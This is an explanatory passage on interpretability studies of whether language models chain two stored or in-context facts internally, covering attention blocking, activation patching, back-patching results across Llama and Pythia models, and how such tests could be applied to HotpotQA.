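A model could represent John Lennon internally but not use that representation to answer, getting "Yoko Ono" from a direct association with "Imagine" instead. To test for this, researchers change the model's internal numbers and check whether the answer changes.

Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the "Imagine" token for seven layers at a time. If the answer changed, it had depended on information from the "Imagine" token. They combined this test with two methods of identifying what information had reached the last token, and detected a transfer of information for 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions.

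Blocking the token removes the song's name as well as the bridge entity, so it would also stop a model that linked "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono. The blocking experiment therefore depends heavily on the filter Biran and colleagues had used to try to exclude such cases. They dropped a question if the model could still answer it without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the relation ("The spouse of Imagine is").

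*Activation patching* replaces internal numbers instead of blocking them. Yao and colleagues used it on one of their small models to find out where the model depended on the last token's list of numbers. At each layer in turn, they replaced that list with the one from a different question and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed.

A stricter version changes only the intermediate result. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, applied it to a small model that has extra internal steps before it answers. The model received numbers $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and had to calculate

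$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. Liang and Pan inserted internal numbers from a problem with the same $x_3$ but a different $s_2$. When they did this at the early internal steps, the answer switched to match the new $s_2$, so the model must have been using the intermediate result.

The model formed every intermediate result for problems with two or three hops. For longer problems, usually only the last one or two were readable. This kind of arithmetic can make earlier results partly irrelevant. For example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number instead, which preserves more of the earlier information, accuracy fell and the traces of intermediate results largely disappeared.

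### When the bridge entity comes too late

A transformer runs through its layers only once before producing a token, unless it is designed to reuse them. If a model stores who John Lennon's wife is in layer 10 but doesn't identify Lennon as the performer until layer 20, it has already passed the layer where it could have looked her up.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions that a model got wrong despite answering both hops correctly on their own. They used *back-patching*, which copies a token's list of numbers from a later layer, inserts it at an earlier layer and runs the model again from there. This gives the model extra layers to finish answering the question.

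| Model | Average layer of the bridge entity, right answers | Average layer of the bridge entity, wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

The last column is for back-patching at the token that ends the first hop, such as "Imagine".

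The evidence for a delay is mixed. In three of the models, the bridge entity appeared clearly later for wrong answers than for correct ones. It appeared at almost the same layer in Llama 2 7B and slightly earlier in the other two.

The back-patching results support the explanation better, but Biran and colleagues scored them leniently, counting a question as corrected if any combination of a later and an earlier layer produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some corrections may have been luck. The researchers present the figures as a measure of potential, since nobody knows in advance which combination will work.

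Balesni and colleagues tested the same idea by controlling where Llama 3 8B stored the invented facts. They trained the facts about marriages into the early layers and the facts about birthplaces into later ones, so that the model would retrieve them in the right order. It still performed close to chance. If order had been the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half of the questions correctly even with the facts stored at random. Training the model to represent the bridge entity at layer 10 didn't help either.

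Lateness may therefore explain some failures with natural facts, but not those with invented ones. Pan and colleagues describe another possible cause, a signal for the bridge entity strong enough to outweigh the signal for the answer. That would fit the small models that answered "Denmark" when the question asked for Denmark's capital.

### Two facts in the prompt

When both facts are in the prompt, a model doesn't have to store the second one in a suitable layer, but it must choose between similar facts. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* with short chains of made-up names. One pattern states that A is a species in the genus B and that genus B belongs to the family C, then asks for A's family.

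Llama 2 7B could complete a chain when it was the only one in the prompt. Adding a second chain of the same kind halved the probability the model gave to the right answer. With up to five chains in the prompt, it gave the right family about the same probability as each of the wrong ones. Evidently it could identify which names were families but not which one belonged to A. Guo and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also failed when the prompt contained distracting chains.

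Researchers trained a three-layer transformer on a simplified version of the task with five chains to see how such guessing could arise. After about 400 training steps, it was choosing among the five final entities at random. A bridge entity appears twice, at the end of one fact and the start of another, whereas a final entity appears only once. The model used this difference to rule out the bridge entities without following any chain.

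After about 800 steps, it suddenly began to answer correctly. It now worked through the chain one layer at a time:

1. Each entity at the end of a fact copies the entity at the start, so B carries a record of A, and C carries a record of B.
2. The final token, which names A, finds the B that carries a record of A and copies it.
3. The final token then finds the C that carries a record of B and gives C as the answer.

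This procedure needs one more layer than the number of hops. A model that guesses and a model that chains give the same answer when the prompt contains only one chain, so we can only tell them apart by including distracting chains.

Brief further training also fixed the problem in Llama 2 7B. After Guo and colleagues trained it on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, it answered reliably with as many as four. They take this as evidence that it had learned the same procedure as the small model. The result fits that explanation, but they inferred Llama's procedure mainly from its answers.

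More recent research models have the same difficulty. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must give the birth year of someone in the second group. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, whatever their design. The paper concludes that this ability emerges late in training.

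Larger commercial models can do much better. In one version of the January 2026 tests, the prompt included tables of all the facts needed for each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It did far worse when it had to recall the same kinds of fact from training.

### Applying the findings to HotpotQA

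None of these experiments used HotpotQA's questions. The closest ones put both facts in the prompt. They suggest that a strong model can connect two facts without writing down any steps, while a weaker one may pick any answer of the right type. Min and colleagues found the same shortcut in the bonobo question, where only one paragraph described an animal.

In some ways, HotpotQA is harder than the prompts with tables. Its paragraphs may name the same person in different ways, while the tables use exactly the same name each time. The order of the facts may also matter, because each token in these models can use information only from earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues always put the first hop before the second, but HotpotQA's paragraphs come in random order.

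A model can read one of the facts a HotpotQA question needs and remember the other, so it may answer correctly even if it can't combine two stored facts.

Finding the bridge entity represented inside a model would be weaker evidence that it chains facts on HotpotQA than in the studies of stored facts. The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" doesn't name John Lennon, so a model that represents him must have recalled him. HotpotQA's paragraphs usually name the bridge entity, and a model will represent names it has just read whether or not it uses them to answer.

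A tester would need to compare two nearly identical prompts. For example, two versions of the Sachin Warrier question could differ only in whether his paragraph names the company in Mumbai or the invented one in Delhi as his employer. If the model follows the link, its internal numbers at the end of the question should represent a different company for each version.

The tester could then copy those numbers from one prompt into the other at a layer before the answer becomes readable. If the answer changed from "Mumbai" to "Delhi", that would be strong evidence that the model used the employer to find the city. The experiment requires access to the model's internal numbers, so outside researchers can run it on open models such as Llama but not on GPT-6 Astra.
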